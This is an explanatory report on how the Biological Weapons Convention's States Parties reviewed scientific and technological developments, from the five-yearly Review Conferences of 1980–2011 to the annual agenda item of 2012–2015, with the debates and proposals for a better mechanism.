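# How the Biological Weapons Convention reviewed science and technology before 2022

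## What the Convention says about new science, and who has to act on it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. Countries could sign it from 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 States Parties (member countries), according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons in war, and several countries reserved a right to retaliate. UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) explains that these reservations reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first. The BWC applies earlier, by banning countries from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons.

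Biology has changed a great deal since 1972, and the States Parties have to work out together what the changes mean for the treaty. Diplomats call this the science and technology (S&T) review. The States Parties organised it in three ways between 1980 and 2021, and in December 2022 they set up a working group whose tasks include recommending a dedicated mechanism for it.

### A ban by purpose

Under Article I, each State Party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means preventive, as with vaccines). The same ban covers any weapon, equipment or means of delivery meant for using such agents in armed conflict or for other hostile ends.

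Article I bans biological agents according to the purpose for which a country holds them, not by listing forbidden germs. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The type and amount of an agent are evidence of its purpose. For example, a vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep a small culture of the anthrax bacterium, but a government that grows far more of it than any vaccine or protective research could need is in breach.

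Under the criterion, the ban applies to a newly engineered pathogen from the day it exists, whereas a list would leave it legal until the States Parties agreed to add it. Article I also covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban applies equally to a toxin from a chemical synthesiser and one from a plant. UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* gives the accepted reading, which is that the ban extends to natural, artificial and altered agents and their components, whether they affect humans, animals or plants. The States Parties have confirmed their broad reading of Article I in the closing declarations of their five-yearly conferences.

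New biology therefore rarely falls outside the ban. In *Implications of Bioscience and Technology Advances for the BTWC* (BTWC is another abbreviation for the Convention), McLeish (2011) reported that two participants in a University of Sussex research project, in a joint response, found it "difficult to consider any science on the outside". But a discovery that the ban covers can still make a violation easier, more tempting or harder to notice. In *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) say that the Convention's scope remains comprehensive, but that advances could change how useful biological weapons appear to be and could undermine export controls. Advances could also help the treaty, for example by improving the detection of disease outbreaks.

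The worry has some historical basis. Bacteriologists identified the causes of many major infections in the late nineteenth century, and German agents used that knowledge for sabotage during the First World War. According to McLaughlin and Nixdorff's *BWPP Biological Weapons Reader* (2009), they painted bacterial cultures onto the nostrils of horses that the Allies had bought in the United States. Later, as McLeish notes, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States drew on mid-century virology and the study of airborne particles in their weapons programmes.

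The number of people with relevant skills has also grown. Revill and colleagues counted 31 countries with academic publications on biotechnology in 1990 and 113 in 2018, while the number of authors rose from 664 to 14,652. These are rough indicators, since hardly any of those authors work on anything dangerous, but they suggest that a review of only a few large state laboratories would miss much of the field.

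A scientific development can matter without raising doubt about the treaty's scope, as a case from 2012 shows. Researchers had modified the H5N1 avian influenza virus so that it passed readily between ferrets. A country that kept such a virus as a weapon would plainly violate Article I. Governments and scientists argued about whether journals should print the full method, and both research papers eventually appeared in full. In *Science, Technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention*, Hart and Trapp use the episode to ask whether anyone can judge such research on its peaceful merits alone when it may also create a security threat.

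The general purpose criterion also makes compliance harder to check, because an inspector can compare the contents of a freezer with a list but has to infer a purpose from indirect signs. Hart and Trapp call the criterion the legal mechanism that keeps the prohibition relevant as science advances, but they think the States Parties have given too little attention to putting it into practice. Some officials said they found it hard to imagine how research, or the use of a new technique, could violate the treaty, particularly outside a traditional state weapons programme. A science review can help by describing what a suspicious use of a new technique would look like.

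### One sentence in Article XII

The duty to look at new science comes from the last sentence of Article XII, which requires the review of the Convention's operation to "take into account any new scientific and technological developments" relevant to the treaty. The article provides for this review to take place at a conference in Geneva five years after entry into force, or earlier if a majority of the States Parties asked for it.

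The treaty contains nothing more on the matter. It does not specify who should examine the science, so government officials, independent scientists or a standing committee would all satisfy the wording. It also does not prescribe a method or define which developments are relevant. The phrase "take into account" requires no particular result, so a conference could hear a summary of recent biology, adopt no finding and still comply with Article XII.

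The article also sets no interval for later reviews. It mentions only one conference, although UNODA's overview summarises it as providing for one "every five years". McLeish concludes that, strictly speaking, the States Parties fulfilled their legal obligation in 1980, when they held the First Review Conference. Later conferences rest on practice and on decisions the States Parties have taken since. The 1980 conference decided that a second should follow about five years later, and the States Parties continued to meet at roughly that interval.

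The Convention says very little about how the review should work, so States Parties can change the review without amending the treaty. But any new arrangement needs the agreement of the other States Parties, and none of them can point to a rule that requires more than the existing arrangement.

Article XII does give the review of the treaty's operation a purpose, which is to assure that "the purposes of the preamble and the provisions of the Convention" are being realised. New science is an input to that review, and the purpose covers much more than the ban in Article I. McLeish calls this an often overlooked reason for following new science, since reviews had traditionally concentrated on whether Article I was broad enough.

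### What a science review is for

A science review can answer several different questions, and each bears on a different obligation.

| Question for the review | Article | What the article provides | What new science can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the scope of the ban still hold? | I | A ban on developing, producing or holding biological weapons | Whether a new type of agent or delivery system raises doubt about the wording |
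| What new risks are there in trade and exchange? | III | A ban on transferring weapons or helping anyone to acquire them | Which equipment, materials and know-how need export controls |
| What new risks are there at home? | IV | A duty to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on national territory | Which laboratories, materials and techniques national law has to reach |
| What new means of investigation exist? | VI | A right to complain to the UN Security Council, and a duty to cooperate in any investigation it starts | How well investigators can trace an outbreak, for example through microbial forensics |
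| What new means of detection and defence exist? | VII | Assistance to a State Party that a violation has put in danger, if the Security Council so decides | How quickly responders can detect, diagnose and treat a disease |
| What can countries share for peaceful use? | X | The fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information | Which vaccines, diagnostic tests and methods are worth sharing, and with whom |

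A single technology is often relevant to several articles of the Convention. Fast DNA sequencing helps doctors identify an outbreak and investigators trace it, and countries without the machines have a claim to cooperation under Article X. DNA synthesis complicates Article III, because a laboratory that can build genetic material has less need to import a sample that customs officers could stop.

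Articles III and X are also in tension. Hart and Trapp describe a long disagreement over export controls. Countries from the Non-Aligned Movement, most of them developing countries, have often argued that such controls are unjustified and discriminatory when the buyer is keeping to the treaty. Other governments reply that they must be able to refuse a sale where they suspect a weapons programme. Governments can therefore use a technical finding about new equipment to argue for restricting it or for sharing it. This helps explain why the choice of who reviews the science, and with what instructions, has been political.

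The UNIDIR study by Revill and colleagues included a survey of what States Parties want from a review. All 41 respondents to the question on risks rated them an important or essential subject. Thirty-eight of 41 gave the same rating to compliance with the treaty, 37 of 41 to the benefits of new science, and 35 of 41 to national implementation. Fewer gave that rating to international cooperation under Article X (28 of 40) and assistance under Article VII (25 of 41).

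Support for cooperation differed between groups, which the overall figure does not show. In the Non-Aligned group, 16 of 17 respondents considered it important or essential, compared with 7 of 16 in the Western Group. Only 42 of the 183 countries then in the treaty took part in the survey, and they chose to do so, so the exact proportions should not carry much weight. The direction of the split is still consistent with the older dispute over export controls.

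### Who can act

The BWC has no treaty organisation to handle such questions. The chemical weapons treaty of 1993 has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with a permanent secretariat and a scientific advisory board that monitors new technology. The BWC also lacks a verification system, a set of procedures by which international inspectors could check whether countries comply. The States Parties held 24 negotiating sessions between 1995 and 2001 on a legally binding instrument to fill that gap, but failed to agree. As a result, the BWC has no inspectors who would keep up with laboratory practice through their ordinary work. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still pointing to the lack of a science body and a means of verification, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

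The Convention has a small secretariat in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU). The Sixth Review Conference created it in 2006 because the treaty makes no provision for institutional support, as UN Geneva (2007) noted when the unit opened. The ISU began work in August 2007 with three professional officers, and three ISU officers staffed the secretariat of the States Parties' meeting in December 2017. The unit prepares and services meetings, distributes the information that countries exchange each year, and stays in touch with scientific institutions. Its mandate, as UNODA sets it out, does not include assessing science. The whole Convention operates on a little over $2.1 million a year, and almost two-thirds of the States Parties pay less than $1,000 each.

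The States Parties make decisions by consensus, so one country's objection is enough to stop a text. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017) explicitly required consensus for "any conclusions or results" of the annual meetings of 2018–2020. For larger conferences, consensus is established practice. CBW Events, which publishes daily reports from the meetings, observed in 2025 that, on past practice, even a specially convened conference could not reach an outcome without it. The treaty text does not require consensus for reviews, and it uses majorities elsewhere, for example in the procedure for amendments.

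Countries prepare their positions in three regional groups: the Western Group, the Eastern European Group, and the Group of the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States. Each has a coordinator who speaks for it, according to UNODA's *BWC Meetings*. The groups also take turns chairing meetings. The Eastern European Group chaired the main annual meeting in 2018, the Western Group in 2019 and the Non-Aligned group in 2020. Russia left the Eastern European Group in 2022 and formed what it called a Group of One.

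Three types of meeting matter for the science review:

- **The Review Conference**, held about every five years, examines the whole treaty. It can adopt shared interpretations, create bodies such as the ISU and decide what happens until the next conference.
- **The Meeting of Experts** is an annual technical meeting, open to all States Parties. It hears presentations, discusses papers that governments submit, and produces a factual report.
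- **The Meeting of States Parties** is an annual diplomatic meeting, usually in December. It receives the experts' report and manages the programme of work, but leaves larger decisions to the Review Conference.

Diplomats call the two annual meetings the intersessional programme because they fall between Review Conferences. There have been four such programmes, in 2003–2005, 2007–2010, 2012–2015 and 2018–2020. Their purpose is to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on agreed topics.

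Experts discuss a scientific concern and agree on a report, diplomats consider that report in December, and the next Review Conference decides whether to act collectively. A country that objects can hold up the text at any of these stages. When experts met in July 2012, shortly after the dispute over the ferret experiments, Hart and Trapp pointed out that any multilateral decision would have to wait until the 2016 Review Conference. Individual governments could act sooner under their own laws.

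The States Parties have fitted the science review into this machinery in three ways:

- **1980–2011:** They considered new science at the Review Conferences themselves, in 1980, 1986, 1991, 1996, 2001–2002, 2006 and 2011.
- **2012–2015:** They made science and technology a standing item on the agenda of the annual meetings.
- **2018–2021:** They gave it a separate two-day Meeting of Experts, known as MX2. The pandemic pushed the 2020 session back to 2021.

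## Reviewing science at the five-yearly Review Conferences, 1980–2011

From 1980 to 2011, the States Parties reviewed new science by exchanging papers before each Review Conference. Governments wrote the papers and the secretariat circulated them. Delegates then agreed on a few lines about science for the Final Declaration, the article-by-article text that a Review Conference adopts by consensus. Most of these lines came under Article I and confirmed that the ban still covered the new science.

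### From a request for papers to a line in the Declaration

Some months before each conference, a preparatory committee of States Parties met to arrange it and to ask for background documents. This request was the closest thing to instructions for writing them. *Relevant Scientific and Technological Developments for the First CWC Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002) describes how the practice began (the CWC is the chemical weapons treaty). In July 1979 the committee asked the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, the depositary governments that keep the Biological Weapons Convention's official records, to write a joint paper. It also invited other countries to comment on the paper or send their own views. The resulting compilation, the United Nations' *Views of States Parties on new scientific and technological developments* (1980), is four pages long.

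For the 1986 conference, the three depositaries wrote separate papers, and any other State Party could add one. McLeish found no request for science papers on record for 1991, but governments sent them. In 1996 and 2001, the committee asked governments to explain how people were applying new developments and how these affected "various aspects of the Convention". The request therefore covered the whole treaty, including its provisions on assistance and cooperation.

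Until 2001, the secretariat reproduced the papers as they arrived. In 2006 it summarised them for the first time, according to the University of Bradford's lecture slides *Development of the BTWC* (2024). The preparatory committee had asked it to include information from international organisations as well, and repeated that request for 2011. The summary still relied mainly on what governments had sent.

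McLeish sorted the national papers into three styles. Most listed advances under technical headings, in no apparent order of importance. Others described a country's own research, for example in biodefence. A few governments reported that they had nothing to submit.

Papers often arrived late. In 2001 the committee wanted all background documents circulated at least four weeks before the conference opened. In practice, Pearson writes, the secretariat circulated each one when it came in, which could be during the conference. The American paper for 1986, part of the United Nations' *Background document on new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention* (1986), is dated 8 September, the day the conference opened. A delegation that wanted its scientists at home to read such a paper would have had to send it to them during the meeting.

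The conferences do not appear to have set aside time to discuss the papers. McLeish bases this finding partly on the accounts of attendees, who recalled that science came up only when delegates were discussing the scope of Article I.

Delegations that wanted new wording on science submitted it to the Committee of the Whole, a working session open to every delegation, then negotiated it. They did not have to draw on the background papers. Pearson thought it correct to keep the papers separate from the negotiations, and pointed out that the papers still informed the people who proposed and negotiated the text. The separation meant that governments did not have to endorse one another's science, but also that no one had to resolve contradictions between papers about a danger.

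### Recombinant DNA: a judgement revised after six years

Recombinant DNA techniques let scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. They were new when the Convention opened for signature, and by 1980 they were an obvious subject for the first review.

The joint paper also covered new infectious diseases, the chemical synthesis of toxins, industrial fermentation and the use of microbes against pests (Whitby, 2005, in *Biocontrol Agents and Plant Inoculants*). The three governments acknowledged that producing and spraying microbes for pest control resembled biological warfare in some basic respects, but they judged that the peaceful potential outweighed the risk. Overall, they found that the developments "do not appear to alter substantially capabilities or incentives" for making biological or toxin weapons.

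The depositaries took the same view of recombinant DNA. They wrote that the techniques could help someone modify microorganisms for warfare, but that the results were unlikely to improve on natural agents enough to create "compelling new motives" in the foreseeable future. But Sweden warned, in comments quoted by the University of Bradford, that the techniques might be used to alter existing agents and that entirely new ones could not be ruled out. The conference in effect sided with the depositaries. Its Declaration stated that Article I had proved "sufficiently comprehensive" to cover recent developments and expressed no concern about them.

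By 1986 the United Kingdom had changed its mind. It recalled the doubts in the 1980 paper and wrote that rapid progress in peaceful research now indicated "greater potential than was perhaps evident at the time". It added that the earlier paper had covered only chemical methods of making toxins and had missed the opportunities offered by genetic engineering. Sweden made similar points more strongly. The 1986 Declaration was the first to mention "apprehensions" about genetic engineering.

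The process could correct a mistaken forecast, but this took six years and depended on one of the original authors choosing to revise it. The Declaration recorded the apprehensions but not how serious delegates thought the danger was or whether they accepted the British revision.

In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the treaty. The Soviet Union therefore had something to hide when its experts wrote the reassuring 1980 assessment with British and American experts. This does not show that the Soviet experts distorted the paper, since the British and American experts endorsed the same finding. But a government with a secret programme has good reason to play down the military uses of new science, and the procedure included no check by independent scientists on what governments wrote.

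### How the wording on Article I grew

After 1980, the passages on science reaffirmed the scope of the ban. They also named fields of research that caused concern and confirmed that Article I applied to them. Both parts grew at successive conferences.

| Review Conference | What the Declaration confirmed about scope | Fields it named as a source of concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Article I covers recent developments | None |
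| 1986 | Natural and artificially created agents and toxins, including synthetic versions of toxins | Microbiology, genetic engineering, biotechnology |
| 1991 | Agents and toxins "naturally or artificially created or altered" | The same three |
| 1996 | The same, "as well as their components" | The same three, plus molecular biology and applications of genome studies |
| 2001–2002 | No Declaration | No Declaration |
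| 2006 | All developments in the life sciences and other relevant sciences | None; the general sentence replaced the list |

Each addition closed a possible loophole. After 1991, for example, a government could hardly argue that the treaty did not cover a natural microbe it had altered. The Declarations do not change the treaty's obligations. Pearson (2001), in *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference*, calls them shared extended understandings and argues that they prevent anyone from misreading the ban as excluding a new technique.

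Readers may assume that a field missing from a list is excluded. The drafters guarded against this by using *inter alia* ("among other things") and deliberately broad terms, but the pressure to add fields continued. In mid-2001, 49 people from 19 countries met in Prague to consider what the next Declaration should contain. More than half were experts from government bodies likely to take part in the Review Conference or advise delegations. Participants added neuroscience, bioinformatics, the study of proteins and other fields to the 1996 list, but then concluded that an ever longer list could become impractical. They preferred the single term "life sciences", with a sentence explaining recent developments. They also wanted the text to mention animals and plants, which they thought earlier Declarations had tended to ignore.

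At the 2006 conference, the States Parties declared that Article I covers every advance in the life sciences, along with those in any other relevant field of science. In its paper for the conference, the Netherlands had worried that hypothetical microscopic machines, built from DNA and protein to imitate the effect of a toxin, might be too artificial for the treaty to cover. It asked for a statement that misusing nanotechnology in this way would violate the treaty. The declaration's general wording, including its reference to other fields, covers the Dutch case without naming it.

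The 2006 sentence left little doubt about which developments Article I covers. It does not help decide which of them deserve attention first, because it treats a minor improvement in a laboratory instrument the same as a major change in what a weapons programme could achieve. None of the Article I passages on science from 1980 to 2006 ranked risks, estimated how soon a danger might arise or assigned anyone to follow it up.

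They also left open how far the ban applies to research, which Article I does not mention. The University of Bradford cites a proposal by the scholar Nicholas Sims for the 2001 conference to declare that States Parties must not conduct, assist or permit research aimed at prohibited production. Sims conceded that it was unclear when a line of research would cross the threshold, but argued that a declaration would shift the burden of proof to the researcher.

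McLeish also argues that governments tended to read "new developments" as the newest discoveries, so their papers neglected new uses of older technology. For example, the internet and large databases were familiar by 2011, but they had changed how biologists worked and shared results. Routinely asking whether Article I was broad enough also encouraged governments to present science as a threat and give less space to its benefits for the treaty.

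### Seven papers in 1996

The scientific material submitted for the Fourth Review Conference was uneven. The main document, the United Nations' *Background Paper on New Scientific and Technological Developments Relevant to the Convention* (1996), contains contributions from Cuba, Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two addenda followed, which Pearson, in *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, attributes to Sweden and Germany. That makes seven contributors, although published counts differ and the University of Bradford gives four. The United Nations issued the Swedish addendum on 21 November, four days before the conference opened.

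The treaty had 140 States Parties in January 1997, according to the Arms Control Association, so about one in twenty had contributed in writing. The University of Bradford counts four contributors in 1986, seven in 1991 and five in 2001, which suggests that participation in 1996 was fairly high by comparison.

Finland read the request as a question about its own inventions and contributed a single sentence, stating that it "has not made any scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". Cuba described the work of nine national institutes on vaccines, diagnostic tests and crops over several pages, but did not discuss what this work meant for the treaty. Germany wrote a page about protection against biological weapons.

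The United Kingdom sent 11 pages that came much closer to a review. It surveyed detection, genetics, vaccines, infectious disease, industrial microbiology and pest control, and then gave its conclusions:

- The treaty still covered all agents and toxins, and it had not held back peaceful research.
- The opportunities for misuse had kept growing, although there had been "no quantum technology leap" since 1991.
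- Nothing suggested that a country able to use advanced methods was any more likely to do so than before, and such methods would carry a greater risk of failure and detection.
- Defences had improved, and negotiators working on a verification system should take account of the trend towards smaller vaccine plants.

This is a brief risk assessment, since it separates what a weapons programme could do from what it would probably choose to do. The United States was more pessimistic in its eight-page paper, writing that confidence in the technical obstacles to biological weapons had eroded since the Convention's early years and that new technology had "significantly complicated" judgements about compliance. Switzerland thought that easier access to the techniques increased the danger of proliferation, and wanted an effective verification regime to address it.

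These governments agreed about the scope of Article I but differed in emphasis about the danger. A scientific discussion might have tested those differences, but the conference had little time for one because it lasted two weeks, a week less than earlier ones. Pearson explains that the States Parties shortened it deliberately, since the negotiations on verification were going on at the same time.

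For the 1996 text, the United States proposed keeping the wording on science much as it had been in 1991, despite the changes its own background paper described. Chile, which had sent no background paper, proposed broader language that mentioned components of agents and applications of human genome research. The final text mentioned components and "any application resulting from genome studies". These additions, which resemble Chile's proposal, were the most visible advance in the wording.

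### A conference without a Declaration, 2001–2002

Bulgaria, South Africa, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States sent papers to the Fifth Review Conference. The British paper, dated 26 October 2001, covered 23 topics in 28 pages and described very rapid progress in genetics since 1996. It was the most ambitious paper in the series so far, but it came out less than four weeks before the conference opened.

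South Africa wrote about microbes that farmers use to control pests or help crops grow. It told the conference that States Parties usually gave threats to plants lower priority than threats to people, even though past weapons programmes had targeted crops. The Prague workshop had made a similar point, so the subject had a reasonable chance of reaching the Declaration.

The conference opened on 19 November 2001 and broke down over the verification talks. After a proposal to end the mandate of the group conducting them, delegates suspended the meeting on 7 December for almost a year. When they returned in November 2002, they agreed on a programme of annual meetings for 2003–2005 but did not adopt a Final Declaration. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2002) consists of a report and annexes.

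The 1996 wording therefore remained the latest agreed statement on science until December 2006. During those ten years, scientists published the human genome sequence, and letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in 2001. The ban itself was unaffected, but the collective review that the States Parties had carried out since 1980 produced nothing in this round, for reasons unrelated to science. The annual meetings that replaced it covered five topics, including disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists, but not a general review of new science. Whitby considers that the new programme further marginalised the issue of plants.

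### Early calls for something better

Governments had asked for a more systematic review since the first conference. Revill and colleagues trace the calls to a statement by Argentina on 10 March 1980, in the conference's second week. The Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany made a joint proposal in 1986. The idea therefore had supporters on both sides of the later disputes over verification and export controls.

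The calls became more specific in 2001. In its background paper, the United Kingdom questioned "whether it is prudent to maintain a five year gap" between assessments. It suggested that the States Parties create a mechanism for reviewing science together more often, with the necessary expertise. The European Union also called for a better process, and Revill and colleagues list statements by Canada and Japan from the same conference. The conference produced no Declaration and the programme that followed was much narrower, so these ideas were not taken up.

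Outside government, participants in Prague asked whether biology was moving too fast for a five-yearly review. They discussed Sims's plan for a committee to oversee the Convention between conferences, advised by a scientific panel and a legal panel. They also noted that the chemical weapons organisation had involved the international chemists' union, and through it national academies of science, in preparing its first review. The BWC had no such link with the equivalent bodies in biology.

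Latin American states also made proposals in 2006. The Sixth Review Conference did not create a science review body, but it gave science a small place in the annual meetings that followed. One topic for 2008 was oversight and education to prevent misuse of advances in bioscience. This covered how scientists should behave, while assessment of the advances themselves was left to the next Review Conference. By December 2010, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon was telling the States Parties that they urgently needed "a structured and regular means of monitoring developments".

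### What practitioners wanted in 2011

The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, examined the options before the Seventh Review Conference of December 2011. McLeish, who led the project, and colleagues used interviews and questionnaires to gather views from 84 people in 16 countries, including past and present delegation members and scientists from public and private laboratories. The scientists worked in fields that governments or the secretariat had already identified as relevant, such as synthetic biology, vaccines and disease surveillance.

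All 84 thought that the States Parties could improve how they collected and shared information on science, and that future reviews should relate science to other articles of the treaty as well as Article I, though some warned against losing sight of the central ban. One suggestion was to hold a dedicated discussion at the Review Conference and write up the outcome in two parts, one describing the chosen topics in technical terms and the other setting out their implications article by article. This would have filled two gaps in the old procedure at fairly low cost, because it required no new institution.

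Among participants with previous experience of the BWC, 90% also wanted reviews between the five-yearly conferences. McLeish does not give the size of this subgroup. The participants spoke as individuals, and people who agree to be interviewed about a process may be more interested than most in changing it. The result is good evidence that practitioners were dissatisfied, but weaker evidence of what their governments would accept.

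Participants disagreed, however, when the researchers asked about details. Some wanted a different scientific topic each year, others a topic linked to the subject of that year's annual meeting, and others a comprehensive survey. A few thought the States Parties should first take stock of existing knowledge to give later reviews a baseline.

They also disagreed about who should do the work. One option was to rely on government scientists, who would consult academics and industry when needed. Another was an expert advisory body or working group, though supporters of outside experts were divided over whether those experts should take part directly. Many of those who wanted closer contact with the scientific community settled on having outside scientists track developments and government experts judge the implications for the treaty. This might keep the technical discussion separate from politics,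 but governments would still make the most contested judgements.

Several participants said that a scientific report should not require consensus. "Disagreement is part of our culture," a group of them said, and others suggested that the report give the majority view and the dissenters write a separate paper. McLeish likewise advised the States Parties to record divergent views, so that diplomats could see the limits of the advice. This fit awkwardly with the States Parties' own practice of deciding by consensus.

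## Science as a yearly agenda item, 2012–2015

In December 2011 the Seventh Review Conference made science and technology a standing agenda item, which meant the States Parties would discuss it at every annual meeting. Reviews became much more frequent, but they had to fit into meetings that already had other business.

### Four proposals for a new review

McLeish reports that governments brought the conference four proposals for reviewing science. India proposed making it an agenda item at the annual meetings. The United Kingdom wanted a new task group with science as one of its streams of work. Australia, Japan and New Zealand proposed a working group. South Africa proposed an open-ended committee, which any State Party could join.

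India's design was the simplest to set up because it used the existing annual meetings, so the States Parties would not have to create a body, decide who could sit on it or pay for extra sessions. But India's *Proposition en vue d'un examen structuré et systématique des nouvelles réalisations scientifiques* (2011) called for more than discussion. Each year's reports would assess what the new science meant for the Convention and make recommendations, and the next Review Conference would take any decisions.

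The conference president's first draft provided for three open-ended working groups, one of them on science, and lengthened the Meeting of Experts to two weeks to make room for them (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2011). The final text contained neither change. In the *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011), the States Parties referred to their limited money and staff and kept to ten meeting days a year.

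The annual meetings of 2003–2010 had mostly dealt with science through related topics, such as oversight and education in 2008 and cooperation on disease surveillance in 2009. India noted that delegates regularly discussed scientific advances themselves, but at side events outside the official sessions. Hart and Trapp describe the 2012–2015 programme as the first systematic look at science since 1992–1993, when a group of government experts studied technical means of verifying the treaty.

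### The mandate

The Final Document set seven topics for the science item, to be repeated every year:

- new developments that people could use in ways contrary to the Convention
- new developments that could benefit it, especially in disease surveillance, diagnosis and mitigation
- measures to strengthen the national management of biological risks in research
- voluntary codes of conduct and other ways to encourage responsible behaviour by scientists, universities and industry
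- education about the risks and benefits of the life sciences
- developments relevant to the work of other bodies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the chemical weapons organisation
- any other relevant developments

This list is close to India's, but the conference dropped India's specific references to bioterrorism and to developments of particular benefit to developing countries. It also weakened the output. The Meeting of Experts would write a factual report of its deliberations instead of an assessment with recommendations, and it could reach conclusions only by consensus. Three of the seven topics concerned how countries supervise and educate scientists, so even this agenda item was not devoted entirely to assessing new science.

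The conference also fixed one scientific theme for each year.

| Year | Theme |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Enabling technologies, including high-throughput systems for sequencing, synthesising and analysing DNA; bioinformatics and computational tools; and systems biology |
| 2013 | Technologies for surveillance, detection, diagnosis and mitigation of infectious diseases, and of similar events caused by toxins, in humans, animals and plants |
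| 2014 | Understanding of pathogenicity, virulence, toxicology, immunology and related issues |
| 2015 | Technologies for producing, dispersing and delivering biological agents and toxins |

Enabling technologies are tools, such as cheap DNA sequencing, that speed up many kinds of research. The four themes covered much of what both a weapons programme and a defence would need. But each theme had only one year, and experts reached the 2015 theme more than three years after governments had chosen it.

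### A day and a half out of ten

The ten days consisted of a five-day Meeting of Experts and a five-day Meeting of States Parties. Little of this time went to science in 2012. According to the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the Meeting of Experts* (2012), the July meeting gave two sessions to science, two to each of the other two standing items, and two to confidence-building measures, the information that countries exchange each year about relevant laboratories and activities.

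The science sessions took up Tuesday and Wednesday mornings, according to CBW Events' *The 2012 Meeting of Experts* (2012). In December, delegates discussed science on Tuesday afternoon and briefly on Thursday, when only Chile and the United Kingdom spoke, according to CBW Events' *The 2012 Meeting of States Parties* (2012). Science therefore received about a day and a half that year, roughly the same as the other topics. Opening statements, administrative reports and negotiations over the final text took up much of the remaining time.

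The July mornings also left little time for discussion, because delegations gave 15 prepared statements in the first session and 16 in the second.

### One year from start to finish

The Implementation Support Unit prepared three background papers on science for the July 2012 meeting, covering enabling technologies, developments that could benefit the Convention, and the H5N1 influenza experiments. One of them, *Science and technology developments that have potential benefits for the Convention* (2012), is eight pages long and dated 28 June, less than three weeks before the meeting opened.

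Eighty-three States Parties attended the 2012 meeting, but the official list of documents includes science papers from only five countries (Australia, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and one from the European Union. Seven months earlier, ten States Parties had supplied science papers for the Review Conference, according to Pearson and Sims in *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference*. Four of the five were among those ten, so the first year of annual reviews brought in few new authors. However, 19 countries gave prepared statements in the two science sessions.

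The papers had different aims. Russia catalogued recent publications by type of danger, such as drug resistance or strains that overcome immunity, and named the countries where the scientists worked. The United Kingdom argued that the States Parties should make neuroscience a focus of their reviews because of the risk of incapacitating weapons. The United States thought many enabling technologies required only "awareness and understanding". DNA synthesis was the only one it thought needed action, and it recommended options such as screening orders. China, too, described a system for screening commercial orders against a central database of pathogen genomes.

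The Chairman had invited several specialists as guests of the meeting, and three of them spoke in the science sessions. One, Marcus Graf, addressed the same problem on behalf of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of companies that make DNA to order. The consortium wanted governments to help define which sequences were dangerous, support a universal screening database that would be kept up to date, and certify providers and users. By Wednesday, delegates had heard about a specific risk, similar suggestions from the United States and China, and an industry request for help, but the meeting had no power to commission further work or decide on a collective response.

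Delegations disagreed more sharply about the influenza experiments. The Netherlands and the United States held a lunchtime side event about them on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Iran told the formal session that the work would fall under the prohibitions in Articles I and III. It asked whether any country could now create dangerous viruses "under the pretext of research on public health". The United States replied that the research was "clearly permitted" and that it responded to a WHO call for a better understanding of how influenza spreads. It conceded that research with both peaceful and hostile uses raised difficult questions in other respects.

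The Meeting of Experts did not take a side in the influenza dispute. Its report is essentially procedural, and delegates adopted it four minutes after reconvening on the last day. The Chairman attached a compilation of more than 40 pages that reproduced points from statements and papers, including both sides of the dispute. The meeting noted that this compilation "had not been agreed and had no status".

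For the December meeting, the Chairman condensed the ideas from July into a synthesis paper and later drafted a final report. Many delegations were unhappy with the draft. They consulted on Thursday evening, received a new version on Friday morning and reopened many of its paragraphs. The meeting adopted the report at 17:56, four minutes before interpretation was due to end. CBW Events reported that Non-Aligned countries seemed broadly content with the text, while many Western countries considered it too weak.

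UN Geneva's *Meeting of States Parties to Biological Weapons Convention Concludes in Geneva* (2012) summarises the meeting's conclusions on science. The diplomats listed four areas that enabling technologies could benefit, such as identifying disease agents, and four ways someone could use these technologies to cause harm, such as finding new mechanisms for disrupting the healthy functioning of humans, animals and plants. They also listed six opportunities to gain the benefits while limiting the risks, including better use of pathogen genetic data by national agencies, and agreed that coordination with the chemical weapons treaty was important.

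This went well beyond the few lines on Article I that earlier Review Conferences had produced, and it took one year instead of five. But the wording was too general to help a national regulator decide which projects to examine, since a phrase about new mechanisms of harm covers a great deal of ordinary medical research.

### Verdicts in 2016

On 26 April 2016, the Royal Society and the Polish and American science academies held a roundtable alongside the preparatory committee for the Eighth Review Conference. They organised it on behalf of IAP, a global network of academies, and participants came from 13 countries. IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* summarises the discussion but does not represent a consensus of the participants. British and American government bodies supported the project, and both governments had papers under consideration.

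Some participants thought the standing item had been useful. It brought scientists and diplomats together in an open meeting, where invited experts and national technical advisers provided a breadth of knowledge that would be hard for a closed committee to match.

Participants complained mostly about procedure. One complaint was that setting topics years in advance was too rigid. They wanted the States Parties to consider gene editing, for instance, which the themes chosen in 2011 did not mention. The mandate did allow discussion of "any other" developments, but someone had to choose to raise a topic that was not in the timetable. The secretariat's 2012 influenza paper, for example, brought a recent event to the meeting.

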